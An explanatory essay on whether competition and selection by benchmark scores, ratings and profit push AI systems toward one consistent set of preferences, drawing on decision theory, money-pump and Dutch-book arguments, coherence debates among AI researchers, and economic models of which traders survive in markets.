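# Whether competition selects AI systems for measured performance rather than consistent preferences

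## What coherence, measured performance and selection mean

AI developers train many candidate models but release few, and buyers choose a few of the models on offer. Both groups choose largely by measured performance, meaning the results from benchmarks, ratings, graders or buyers that are recorded and acted on. This creates selection pressure, meaning that a trait becomes more common because developers, buyers or training procedures keep, copy or reinforce the systems that have it. A system has preference coherence if its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, with consistent trade-offs between them. Researchers disagree about whether selection for measured performance makes this trait more common.

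Suppose a company uses one model as both a coding agent and an adviser to its managers. It does both jobs well. In each, it sometimes has to choose between saving an engineer an hour and saving the company 15 computing credits. It saves the credits when coding and the hour when advising. Nobody complains, because the code runs and the managers like the advice.

The company is fictional, but real models show the pattern. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same paired choices as bare questions and inside four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script). The larger task in which a choice comes up is its deployment context. An exchange rate is how much of one good a system would give up for a unit of another, inferred from its choices. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was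 2.47 times the lowest.

On one view, competition will eventually remove such mismatches. A system that values the same thing differently in different situations wastes resources, so the systems that win customers will have a single consistent set of preferences. In the limit, they will be expected-utility maximizers, agents whose choices can be described as maximizing the probability-weighted average of one utility function. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) presents a related but more cautious view, in which there is pressure toward coherence but it may often be too weak to matter.

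On the opposing view, competition rewards competence only where somebody measures it. The company's test suite checks whether the code runs, and the managers' ratings reflect whether they liked the advice. Neither score drops if the system values an engineer's hour differently in the two roles. Systems could then remain inconsistent across domains, however good they became in each.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

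Decision theorists define coherent preferences by a short list of axioms, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Here, A ≼ B means that B is at least as preferable as A, and {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare every pair of options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. The ranking has no cycles.
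- Independence: if A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p. Mixing the same third outcome into both options leaves their order alone.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

People violate independence in well-known cases. In a version of Maurice Allais's paradox, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people then prefer the 33% chance of $2,500. Under independence, the same change to both options should not reverse their preference.

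John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility, EU(L) = Σ pₖ·u(Oₖ), the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. The utilities are derived from the agent's choices. Suppose a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's is 4. Both scales describe the same preferences because only the relative distances between utilities matter.

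Calling an agent representable as an expected-utility maximizer therefore describes the pattern of its choices. The agent need not contain a utility function or calculate anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000. If no options fall in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 just as well as one of $590,000, and he may never have thought of a price.

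Treating preference as nothing more than a disposition to choose suits AI systems because it takes no stand on whether they want anything. But it also means that a model satisfies completeness whenever the tester forces it to choose between A and B, even if it has no settled ranking of them. Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behavior maximizes some utility function over complete histories of the world, so the claim that a system is coherent has content only once someone has specified which outcomes count as the same.

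### Local and global coherence

The two-role model satisfies the axioms within each role. It has local coherence (preference coherence among a system's choices within one domain or kind of task) but not global coherence (preference coherence across all the domains and contexts in which the system acts).

The economists Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) formalize this idea in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They consider a decision maker who sorts choice problems into groups and applies a separate ranking to each group. Their example is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining both orders takes two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The switch may be reasonable, because frog's legs on the menu suggest that the kitchen can cook a steak. A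 decision maker whose choices all fit one ranking is rational in the ordinary economic sense.

Any pattern of choice can be explained with enough rankings. Kalai and his coauthors prove that N − 1 rankings always suffice for choices among N alternatives, and that as N grows, nearly every pattern requires that many. Describing a model as having one ranking for coding and another for advising is therefore informative, but giving it a new ranking for every prompt is not, because that could fit any behavior.

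The mismatch in the company could have a good reason, as the diner's choices did. If engineers are overworked in the weeks when managers ask for advice, an hour saved then is a different and better outcome, so valuing it at more credits is not inconsistent. The mismatch counts against global coherence only if the hour and the credits are the same in both roles in every respect that should matter.

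Local coherence can also fail. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to quantify a user's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between what the user would pay for two items should equal the payment that makes the user indifferent to swapping them. The models' judgments showed large, persistent gaps between these two amounts, even though each judgment concerned one person and one kind of purchase.

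A test in one domain also doesn't show how a system will behave in another. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured 54 models' attitudes to risk through surveys, choices between lotteries, and the advice the models gave on dilemmas that people had written. Lottery choices did not predict how risky the advice was, but survey answers did, and the same holds for people. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff when researchers elicited their preferences directly than when the models played strategic games.

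### A money pump across two contexts

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. In the textbook version, someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, pays a little for each swap and ends up with the item they started with and less money. A system whose preferences differ between two contexts can also be money-pumped, even if its preferences within each context contain no cycle.

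Suppose the system values an engineer's hour at 10 computing credits when coding and at 24 when advising. It starts with one engineer's hour and 30 credits.

| Context | Trade | Gain at that context's rate | Holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one X = 10 Y) | Sells one X for 11 Y | 1 Y | No X, 41 Y |
| B (one X = 24 Y) | Buys one X for 23 Y | 1 Y | One X, 18 Y |

Each trade looks like a gain of 1 Y where it happens, but together they lose 12 Y. A system with a single exchange rate could not make both, since selling at 11 requires a rate of at most 11 and buying at 23 requires at least 23. A second round leaves the system with 6 Y. In the third round, it sells its X and has 17 Y, which is not enough to buy the X back.

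A money pump works only if the agent's holdings carry over from one trade to the next. A chatbot that answers hypothetical questions in separate sessions owns no hours or credits, so it loses nothing by answering inconsistently. The pump also requires a trader with access to both contexts. If one firm uses the model for coding and another uses it for advice, and nobody deals with both, nobody can exploit the difference between the two prices.

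Finally, the system must fail to notice the money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains that an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can defeat the textbook pump by reasoning backward from the last offer and turning down a trade that leads to a loss. Gustafsson builds other pumps that catch even a far-sighted agent with cyclic preferences, but he holds the agent's preferences fixed, while those of the two-role model change with the context. He also requires that the exploiter know nothing the agent does not, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. A model with no memory of its other sessions is less informed than its exploiter, so its loss is no sign of irrationality either, but its owner still loses the 12 Y.

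The company can lose credits even without a trader if the two contexts draw on one budget. Suppose the coding agent gives up engineers' hours for 11 credits each while managers, on the adviser's recommendation, buy hours at 23. The company then loses 12 credits on every hour it gives up and buys back. People make similar mistakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, showed that nearly anyone who evaluates decisions separately will, for some pair of simple gambles, choose a combination that is worse than another available one. The exceptions are people whose attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much they already have. In their laboratory experiment, with real money at stake, 28 percent of participants chose such a combination.

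### Preferences, probabilities and repeated answers

People also call a model consistent when its probabilities add up or when it gives the same answer every time, but these properties are different from preference coherence.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested the probabilities of 15 models by asking about future stock returns, one question per session. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either, although the first two sum to only 0.7833. If a bettor could trade at these probabilities, buying a third of a unit on each part and selling a third of a unit on the whole would make about 0.011 whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities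 are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as they would be for a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150%.

Dutch books concern degrees of belief, and *There are no coherence theorems* points out that they place no constraint on preferences. A model could give coherent odds on the weather and still price an engineer's hour at 10 credits in one role and 24 in the other. Beliefs and preferences are easiest to separate when the odds are given, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. An agent that has to supply its own odds counts as an expected-utility maximizer only if its probabilities are coherent as well as its preferences.

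Repeatability is how consistently an agent gets the same result when it runs the same task again. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score repeatability as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that fails every run of every task therefore gets the maximum score of 1, while one that succeeds in half its runs of each task gets 0.

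The two-role model could give the same answers a thousand times and still have both of its exchange rates. Stable answers can even fit a utility function on the cases a tester included but become inconsistent once new cases are added. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes the form this failure takes, in which a model prefers A to B and a variant, A+, to A, but prefers B to A+. Conversely, an agent might use one exchange rate everywhere but give inconsistent probabilities and finish the same job only on some days.

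### Where selection happens and who measures

Selection acts on AI systems at three stages, the first of which is training. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's behavior more likely when a grader scores it highly. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another model, and it usually scores one attempt at one task. Selection at this stage changes how a single model tends to behave.

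The developer then chooses which model to release by comparing candidates on benchmark averages, trial users' ratings, safety tests and running costs. Rabanser and colleagues observe that evaluation of agents centers on the mean rate of task success. This mean doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. An agent that solves the same half of its tasks on every run and one that solves each task on half its runs both average 50%, but the first scores 1 on the measure of repeatability and the second scores 0.

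Buyers choose last, deciding which released model to use and whether to keep paying for it. A company may run its own trial tasks, compare prices and published scores, and count how many jobs the model completes. Individual users mostly go by whether they liked the answers.

All of these checks could miss a mismatch between 10 credits and 24. A grader that scores one piece of code has nothing to compare it with. The developer would find the mismatch only by posing the same choices in several contexts, as Trhlik and colleagues did with more than 1.2 million paired decisions. To notice it, a buyer would have to run both roles on one budget and track spending across them, and even then might attribute the missing 12 credits to something else.

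## The argument that competition produces coherent agents, and the replies

The idea that competition will find and remove a loss like the company's 12 credits is older than today's language models. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
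2. Agents that follow dominated strategies waste resources, so rivals overtake them, developers replace them, or they correct themselves.
3. The agents that remain will therefore behave like expected-utility maximizers.

### How inconsistent choices waste resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a hospital administrator named Robert to illustrate how inconsistent decisions waste resources. Suppose Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, and $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he is spending $1,000,000 to save one life while refusing to spend $100 to save another. If he gave up the transplant and bought both alternatives instead,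 he would save 102 more lives and have $890,000 left over. Whenever no single price per life fits his decisions, he can make a similar swap, as long as each option is small compared with the budget.

An observer can detect waste without knowing how an agent weighs two goods. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, whatever an orange is worth to her.

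Or perhaps Alice wanted to make exactly those three trades. Shah's point that any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories is an objection here. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot would do after each history and 0 to everything else. The theorems alone therefore exclude no behavior. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped this traveler, because the traveler wanted the trip. We can call a loss waste only if we assume something about what the agent wants. In Alice's case, we assume that she wants fruit and doesn't care how she gets it.

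With a commercial AI system, the owner can supply that premise, because the company wants credits and engineers' time. The company has lost 12 credits even if some utility function over histories makes the model's trades look sensible.

The argument is still incomplete even after we settle what the agent cares about. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviews the theorems that people cite for the first premise and finds that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

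Completeness matters because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. If the person were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps cannot be an expected-utility maximizer, but it need not lose anything as a result.

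Suppose the agent owns A. It has a preferential gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than when it started. It can prevent this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

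The two-role model may be an agent of this kind. Perhaps it has no settled preference when an hour costs between 10 and 24 credits, and context decides what it chooses. It could then sell its hour for 11 credits while coding. Under Thornley's rule, it would refuse to buy an hour back for 23, because that would leave it with one hour and 18 credits after it had turned down one hour and 30 credits. Its preferences would still be incomplete, but nobody could money-pump it. The rule requires remembering past offers, which a model working in separate sessions may be unable to do.

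Training may not close such gaps. Developers usually collect human preference data by making people pick one of two alternatives, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this leaves no way to call the alternatives incomparable. A model trained on such data learns to pick something every time, but its choice may still vary with context.

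### Whether competitors punish the waste

The economic part of the argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His March 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), argued that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money. Other agents therefore push everyone in an economy toward rational behavior, much as competing species do in evolution. But he thought this pressure affects only the behaviors that competitors are currently exploiting. He also said that global irrationality often comes from a conflict between two or more local rationalities, which is a fair description of a model with a workable exchange rate in each role. On his account, competition would not correct the mismatch between roles until somebody began to profit from it.

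*Agency and Coherence* describes a form of selection that starts before replicators exploit each other. In a population of replicators with random reflexes for turning one situation into another, some will turn A into B, B into C and C back into A. A replicator that avoids such cycles is more likely to reach the situations that help it reproduce, so coherent replicators become more common. The pressure then increases, because inanimate surroundings trap an incoherent replicator only by chance, whereas a coherent rival will look for it and exploit it. The essay also notes that developers generally train machine-learning models without such rivals, so the pressure on these models is weaker.

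Coherence can also be a net disadvantage if it slows an agent down. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move on 1% of its steps. If one such move loses the race, the faster agent wins an n-step race with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.505 for 68 steps and just under 0.5 for 69. It therefore wins most races of up to 68 steps and loses most longer ones.

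In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales doubts that the benefits of being immune to every money pump would outweigh the drawbacks. Company boards face strong competitive pressure to make good decisions, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose one director ranks X above Y above Z, another ranks Y above Z above X, and a third ranks Z above X above Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Presumably boards keep voting because few people exploit such cycles, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

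Someone who wants a company's money also has easier methods than exploiting inconsistent preferences, such as lying to it or knowing more about the market, and these work just as well on a perfectly coherent agent. The effort put into making a system's preferences consistent could also have gone into making it better at finance. Bales finds a weaker claim more plausible: development pushes advanced systems toward coherence mostly in situations they meet often and those where exploitation is a serious risk. A mismatch between two roles fits neither description if no outsider deals with both roles at once.

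### Whether an incoherent agent would reform itself

Omohundro relied on self-improvement to remove the weaknesses that competition leaves. He argued that a system examining its own design will consider every weakness it might have, including those that no one is exploiting yet. It has an incentive to remove them all if doing so does not take too many resources. The limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

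In a page for AI Impacts, Grace lists four conditions for an agent to reform in this way. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The likely loss must be large enough to bother with. The agent must treat that loss as a reason to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. The two-role model would have trouble detecting the inconsistency, because it never sees both rates in a single session. It probably couldn't retrain itself either. Its developer could, but would first have to find the problem.

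Grace thinks there is a force toward coherence despite Shah's objection. She argues that some behaviors are more likely than others, even if any behavior could be coherent, and that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences that actually produce its behavior, not on a utility function an observer could fit to it. She imagines an assistant that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without mornings. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence, but if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

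Grace also expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, only less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones is likely to settle on about 12. It is unlikely to come to prefer an elaborate series of trades that happens to justify its past behavior.

Her argument has an exception for preferences that depend on context. A creature that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is not incoherent if it really cares what day it is, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. But an AI's owner may have a reason to remove a mismatch between its preferences and their own. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better.

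Grace is also unsure whether a truly incoherent agent has any reason, by its own values, to become coherent. If the two-role model values an hour at both 10 credits and 24, then 10 credits are worth as much to it as 24, and losing 14 credits costs it nothing. After a round of bad trades, adopting a single rate is the obvious response only for someone who already values credits consistently. The model could conclude that it should adopt one, but it could also conclude that the loss was fine because each trade that led to it was good, a possibility that AI Impacts allows for.

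Bales describes a similar problem for an AI that designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor must drop one of these preferences, and might then pay to exchange C for A. The original AI would see this as paying to get something worse.

Nobody knows how strong the force toward coherence is. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's paradox, even after hundreds of thousands of years under this force. She treats this as weak evidence about AI, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution that long.

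### What selection by scores can and cannot remove

If rivals may never exploit an agent's inconsistency and the agent may never correct it, much depends on the developers and buyers who decide which systems to keep. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research program on what kinds of agents selection produces. A selection theorem identifies features of agents that natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favor across a broad class of environments. The program covers both deliberate and impersonal selection. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others, and of market traders who thrive or go bankrupt.

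Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as early selection theorems, but he thinks that neither their assumptions nor their picture of an agent is quite right for real agents. For an agent with internal state, for example, a related argument leads only to the weaker conclusion that the agent need act like a committee whose members have different utility functions, avoiding any choice that another option would improve on for one member without hurting the rest. If one member values an engineer's hour at 10 credits, another values it at 24, and both must approve every trade, the committee would sell an hour only for more than 24 credits and buy one only for less than 10. It could never lose credits by selling an hour and buying it back, but no single exchange rate would fit its choices.

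Other selection theorems make precise the idea that selection shapes only what somebody tests. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Let p be the event's probability and m = |p − ½| its distance from a coin flip. An agent that always takes the better side wins with probability ½ + m. One that takes the worse side with probability w wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw. Nayebi defines regret, δ, as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up, so

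δ = 4mw / (1 + 2m).

For an event with an 80% chance, m is 0.3 and δ is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 1.5% on such bets can therefore take the wrong side at most 2% of the time. To do that well, it has to distinguish situations that call for opposite bets and remember whatever sets them apart. Necessity "is task-relative," as Nayebi puts it, so the proof doesn't show that the agent must make distinctions that no test depends on.

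These theorems concern what an agent must predict and remember, so they apply to its preferences only by analogy. But the measured-performance argument has the same shape:

1. Developers, buyers and training procedures select systems by their scores.
2. The scores cover only some of the choices a system makes.
3. When two domains have separate scores, a mismatch between the system's trade-offs in one and its trade-offs in the other lowers neither score.
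4. So nothing removes the mismatch.

The claim that selectors go by scores is nearly true by definition, because measured performance includes anything that a buyer records and acts on. The exception is selection that happens without anyone choosing. A trader with bad habits can go bankrupt even if no one has measured the habits, and a company that loses credits through its model's mismatch earns less than a rival that doesn't. Profit is in effect a crude score that covers every choice at once. If the loss from the mismatch is small compared with the company's other costs, or if its rivals use the same model and have the same loss, differences in profit will do little to remove the mismatch.

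The claim that scores cover only some choices is easier to defend. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool for proving inequalities that has a high pass rate because its benchmark is full of short template problems, while the mathematician using it needs one nontrivial lemma. Even when a test covers a choice, the result may reveal little about the preference behind it. A grader who checks whether a system prefers an engineer's hour to 15 credits can't tell whether the system values the hour at 16 credits or 24. Nayebi proves a similar result for beliefs. An agent's best even-odds bet is the same whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance, so a tester needs bets against a range of known probabilities to learn which probability the agent assigns. To find an exchange rate, a tester would likewise have to vary the number of credits on offer.

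The premise about separate scores is the most vulnerable of the three, because it holds only if systems can score well in each role with a range of trade-offs. Suppose the company sets the value of an engineer's hour at 15 credits and grades both coding and advising by that standard. A system that valued the hour at 10 credits in one role and 24 in the other would lose points in both. Selection would pull both rates toward 15, making the system more consistent even though nobody had compared the two rates.

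Inconsistent standards can do the opposite, so that selection creates the mismatch. If the coding grader penalizes the use of credits and ignores engineers' time, while managers give high ratings to advice that saves time, the system with the best scores will be one with two exchange rates between credits and time. Nayebi has a similar result. When the right bet on the same question differs between two settings, an agent must keep track of which setting it is in to achieve low regret.

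Even if all three premises hold, "nothing removes the mismatch" is too strong, because the premises concern only selection by scores. A developer might decide to test for consistency. A single network that learns both jobs might carry a habit from one to the other, or might learn one general strategy because that is easier than learning two. So a trait that no score rewards can still appear. Whether it does depends on how training works, which the premises do not cover.

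### Long tasks and the trade-offs between them

Defenders of the coherence argument have a stronger reply that doesn't depend on anyone running a money pump. Developers train models on long tasks and grade the final result, so a model that keeps undoing its own work gets a poor grade. Training therefore selects systems that steer effectively toward outcomes, and doing this well over many steps requires choices that are consistent with one another.

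*Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky making a version of this point. An agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If training removes this loss of one apple, it has made two of the agent's decisions agree. Enough such corrections can make the agent consistent overall, although no mechanism inside it enforces consistency at every point. In Yudkowsky's view, the agent's power comes from how well its parts agree.

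Results on what agents must learn also suggest that long tasks impose more structure than short ones. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an optimal agent that is myopic, caring only about the immediate result, need not learn how likely its actions are to lead from one state of the world to another. In Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments, the agent must commit in advance to how often an action will produce a given result over n attempts, and part of the possible error in its implied world model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An agent that performs well over many attempts must therefore have a more accurate model than one that faces a single attempt.

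Suppose the company now gives the two-role model a three-month project with a budget of 500 credits and 40 hours of engineers' time. The model writes the code and advises the managers. If it loses credits by giving up hours and buying them back, the loss comes out of the project's budget and lowers the one result by which the company will judge it. Selection would therefore push the model toward a single exchange rate between credits and hours within the project. The earlier mismatch between two domains is now a failure of local coherence in one larger task.

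But doing well on each task leaves the trade-offs between tasks open. Suppose a model works on two projects with separate budgets, and the clients score the results by U₁ and U₂. If the model gets the highest possible expected score on each project, it also maximizes

w₁·E[U₁] + w₂·E[U₂]

for any positive weights w₁ and w₂. Its results can't reveal the weights, because it never has to give up some of one client's score to raise the other's. U₁ might value an engineer's hour at 10 credits, and U₂ at 24. The model would then steer perfectly on both projects while using two exchange rates.

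A defender could answer that this model still maximizes a single utility function, the weighted sum. That is true if an hour on one project counts as a different outcome from an hour on the other, just as a red ball on Tuesday may differ from a red ball on Wednesday. But the sum does not predict what the model would give up for an hour on a third project, as a single exchange rate would. Being able to make such predictions is much of the reason for calling a system coherent.

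The weights matter once the projects compete for resources. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot that also plays checkers and has to decide which game to play next. If the two projects share a budget, the model has to decide where each credit and each hour should go. Using two exchange rates then wastes credits and lowers the projects' combined score. How far long tasks push a system toward global coherence therefore depends on how much of its work draws on common resources and counts toward one score. A firm could judge its model solely by the whole company's yearly profit, which would reflect every trade-off the model made, but it would get only one number a year and would struggle to tell which of the model's thousands of choices to correct.

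## Models from economics and biology of what selection rewards

Profit may be too crude a score for a firm to learn much from, but economists have argued that it can shape a whole industry even if no firm corrects its own behavior. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had gas stations. Anyone who knew where the stations were could predict which road the remaining travelers would be on, although no driver had planned for fuel. Firms need profit to keep going, just as cars need gasoline, so the survivors are those whose habits happen to suit conditions, whether through calculation, imitation or luck.

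Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that firms that come nowhere near maximizing profit lose their resources, so economists can predict what the survivors will do by treating them as if they maximized it. He compared the surviving firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each had worked out where the sunlight would be.

The argument that competition produces coherent agents is close to Friedman's, with expected utility in place of profit. Alchian's version supports a much weaker conclusion, because his firms need only make a positive profit and beat the rivals they actually face. Likewise, we can infer from the cars still on the road that their drivers found fuel, but nothing else about how those drivers make decisions. To choose between the two versions, we need to know which mistakes are serious enough to drive out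 the people who make them. Economists have studied this most closely for mistaken beliefs.

### Which traders keep their money

Suppose two traders, Ann and Beth, bet every day on whether it will rain, and the true chance is always 80%. Each divides all her wealth between bets on rain and no rain, and they share the pot in proportion to their stakes on the correct outcome. Ann puts 80% of her money on rain and Beth puts 50%. A dollar of Ann's wealth turns into 1.6 times as much as a dollar of Beth's on a wet day, and 0.4 times as much on a dry day. After ten days, eight of them wet, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Beth's has grown by a factor of 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9.

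The better forecaster doesn't always end up richer, though. Suppose Ann knows the true chance but is so cautious that she stakes only 60% on rain, while Beth wrongly puts the chance at 75% and stakes 75%. Over the same ten days, Beth's wealth more than doubles relative to Ann's. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their results eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the richest traders may not be the most accurate.

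Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that when equally patient traders can choose how much to save, those with accurate predictions prosper and drive out the rest. A trader who bets too timidly can make up for it by saving more.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) identifies the conditions under which this holds. A market is complete if people can trade claims on every possible future, such as a dollar payable only if it rains on both Monday and Tuesday. In a complete market, a trader's survival depends entirely on beliefs and discount factors (how much each trader values consumption tomorrow relative to the same consumption today). A trader who thinks a future is unlikely sells her claims on it to people who think it is likely. If she is wrong, the futures she sold tend to happen, and she has less and less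 to consume.

A patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. In the rain example, believing the chance of rain is 50% does the same long-run damage as cutting one's discount factor by about 18%. A trader with that belief and a discount factor of 0.97 would outlast a perfect forecaster whose factor was below 0.80. All else equal, the market also favors traders who update by Bayes's rule and initially give the truth some weight. Among those traders, it favors the ones with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because they learn faster.

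Attitudes to risk do not affect survival in a complete market, where traders who are equally patient and have equally accurate beliefs all survive. The theorems offer only limited support for the coherence argument because they assume that every trader has consistent preferences. They show that the market selects for patience and accurate beliefs, but they cannot show that inconsistent traders lose.

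Blume and Easley also show that the result can fail in incomplete markets. Suppose people can save only in bonds, and one of them wrongly expects to lose her job. She saves more than her better-informed neighbors and may end up richer. In a complete market, they would have profited from her mistake by selling her unemployment insurance, but here nobody can sell it. The market for AI systems is far from complete. Nobody sells a claim that pays out when a coding agent and an adviser disagree about the price of an engineer's hour, and the models have no wealth to lose.

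### When exploiters compete with one another

Omohundro expected adversaries to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money. Economists use the same argument to rule out strange preferences. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) distinguishes two versions of the argument's last step. In the first, consumers who accept trades that impoverish them go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. In the second, such trades are rare in practice, so the preferences behind them must be rare too.

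Both versions leave out competition among the exploiters. Laibson imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save his life and would therefore pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market he pays the same price as everyone else, so the mistake costs him nothing. But if he believes that only one farm's apples will work, the farmer can charge him a fortune.

Laibson's main example is a consumer he calls Naif, who lives for three days. Each day she gives full weight to the present and half weight to each later day. On day 1 she therefore maximizes

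ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are what she consumes on each day. At that point she cares equally about days 2 and 3, and expects to go on doing so. When day 2 comes, she cares twice as much about day 2. She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, and meets either a single trader who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers or a competitive market.

| Naif's holdings for days 1, 2 and 3 | Single trader | Competitive market |
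|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers Naif just enough each time to make her accept, and keeps the difference. She ends up with less on every day than she started with. In the competitive market, traders bid against each other until a unit on one day trades for a unit on another. Naif evens out her units across days 2 and 3, changes her mind, and trades back to where she began, so she loses nothing even though she has been just as inconsistent.

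Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own. This holds for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behavior, and for any preferences in which the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on another's. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different restriction on changing tastes that also prevents a consumer from impoverishing herself in a market.

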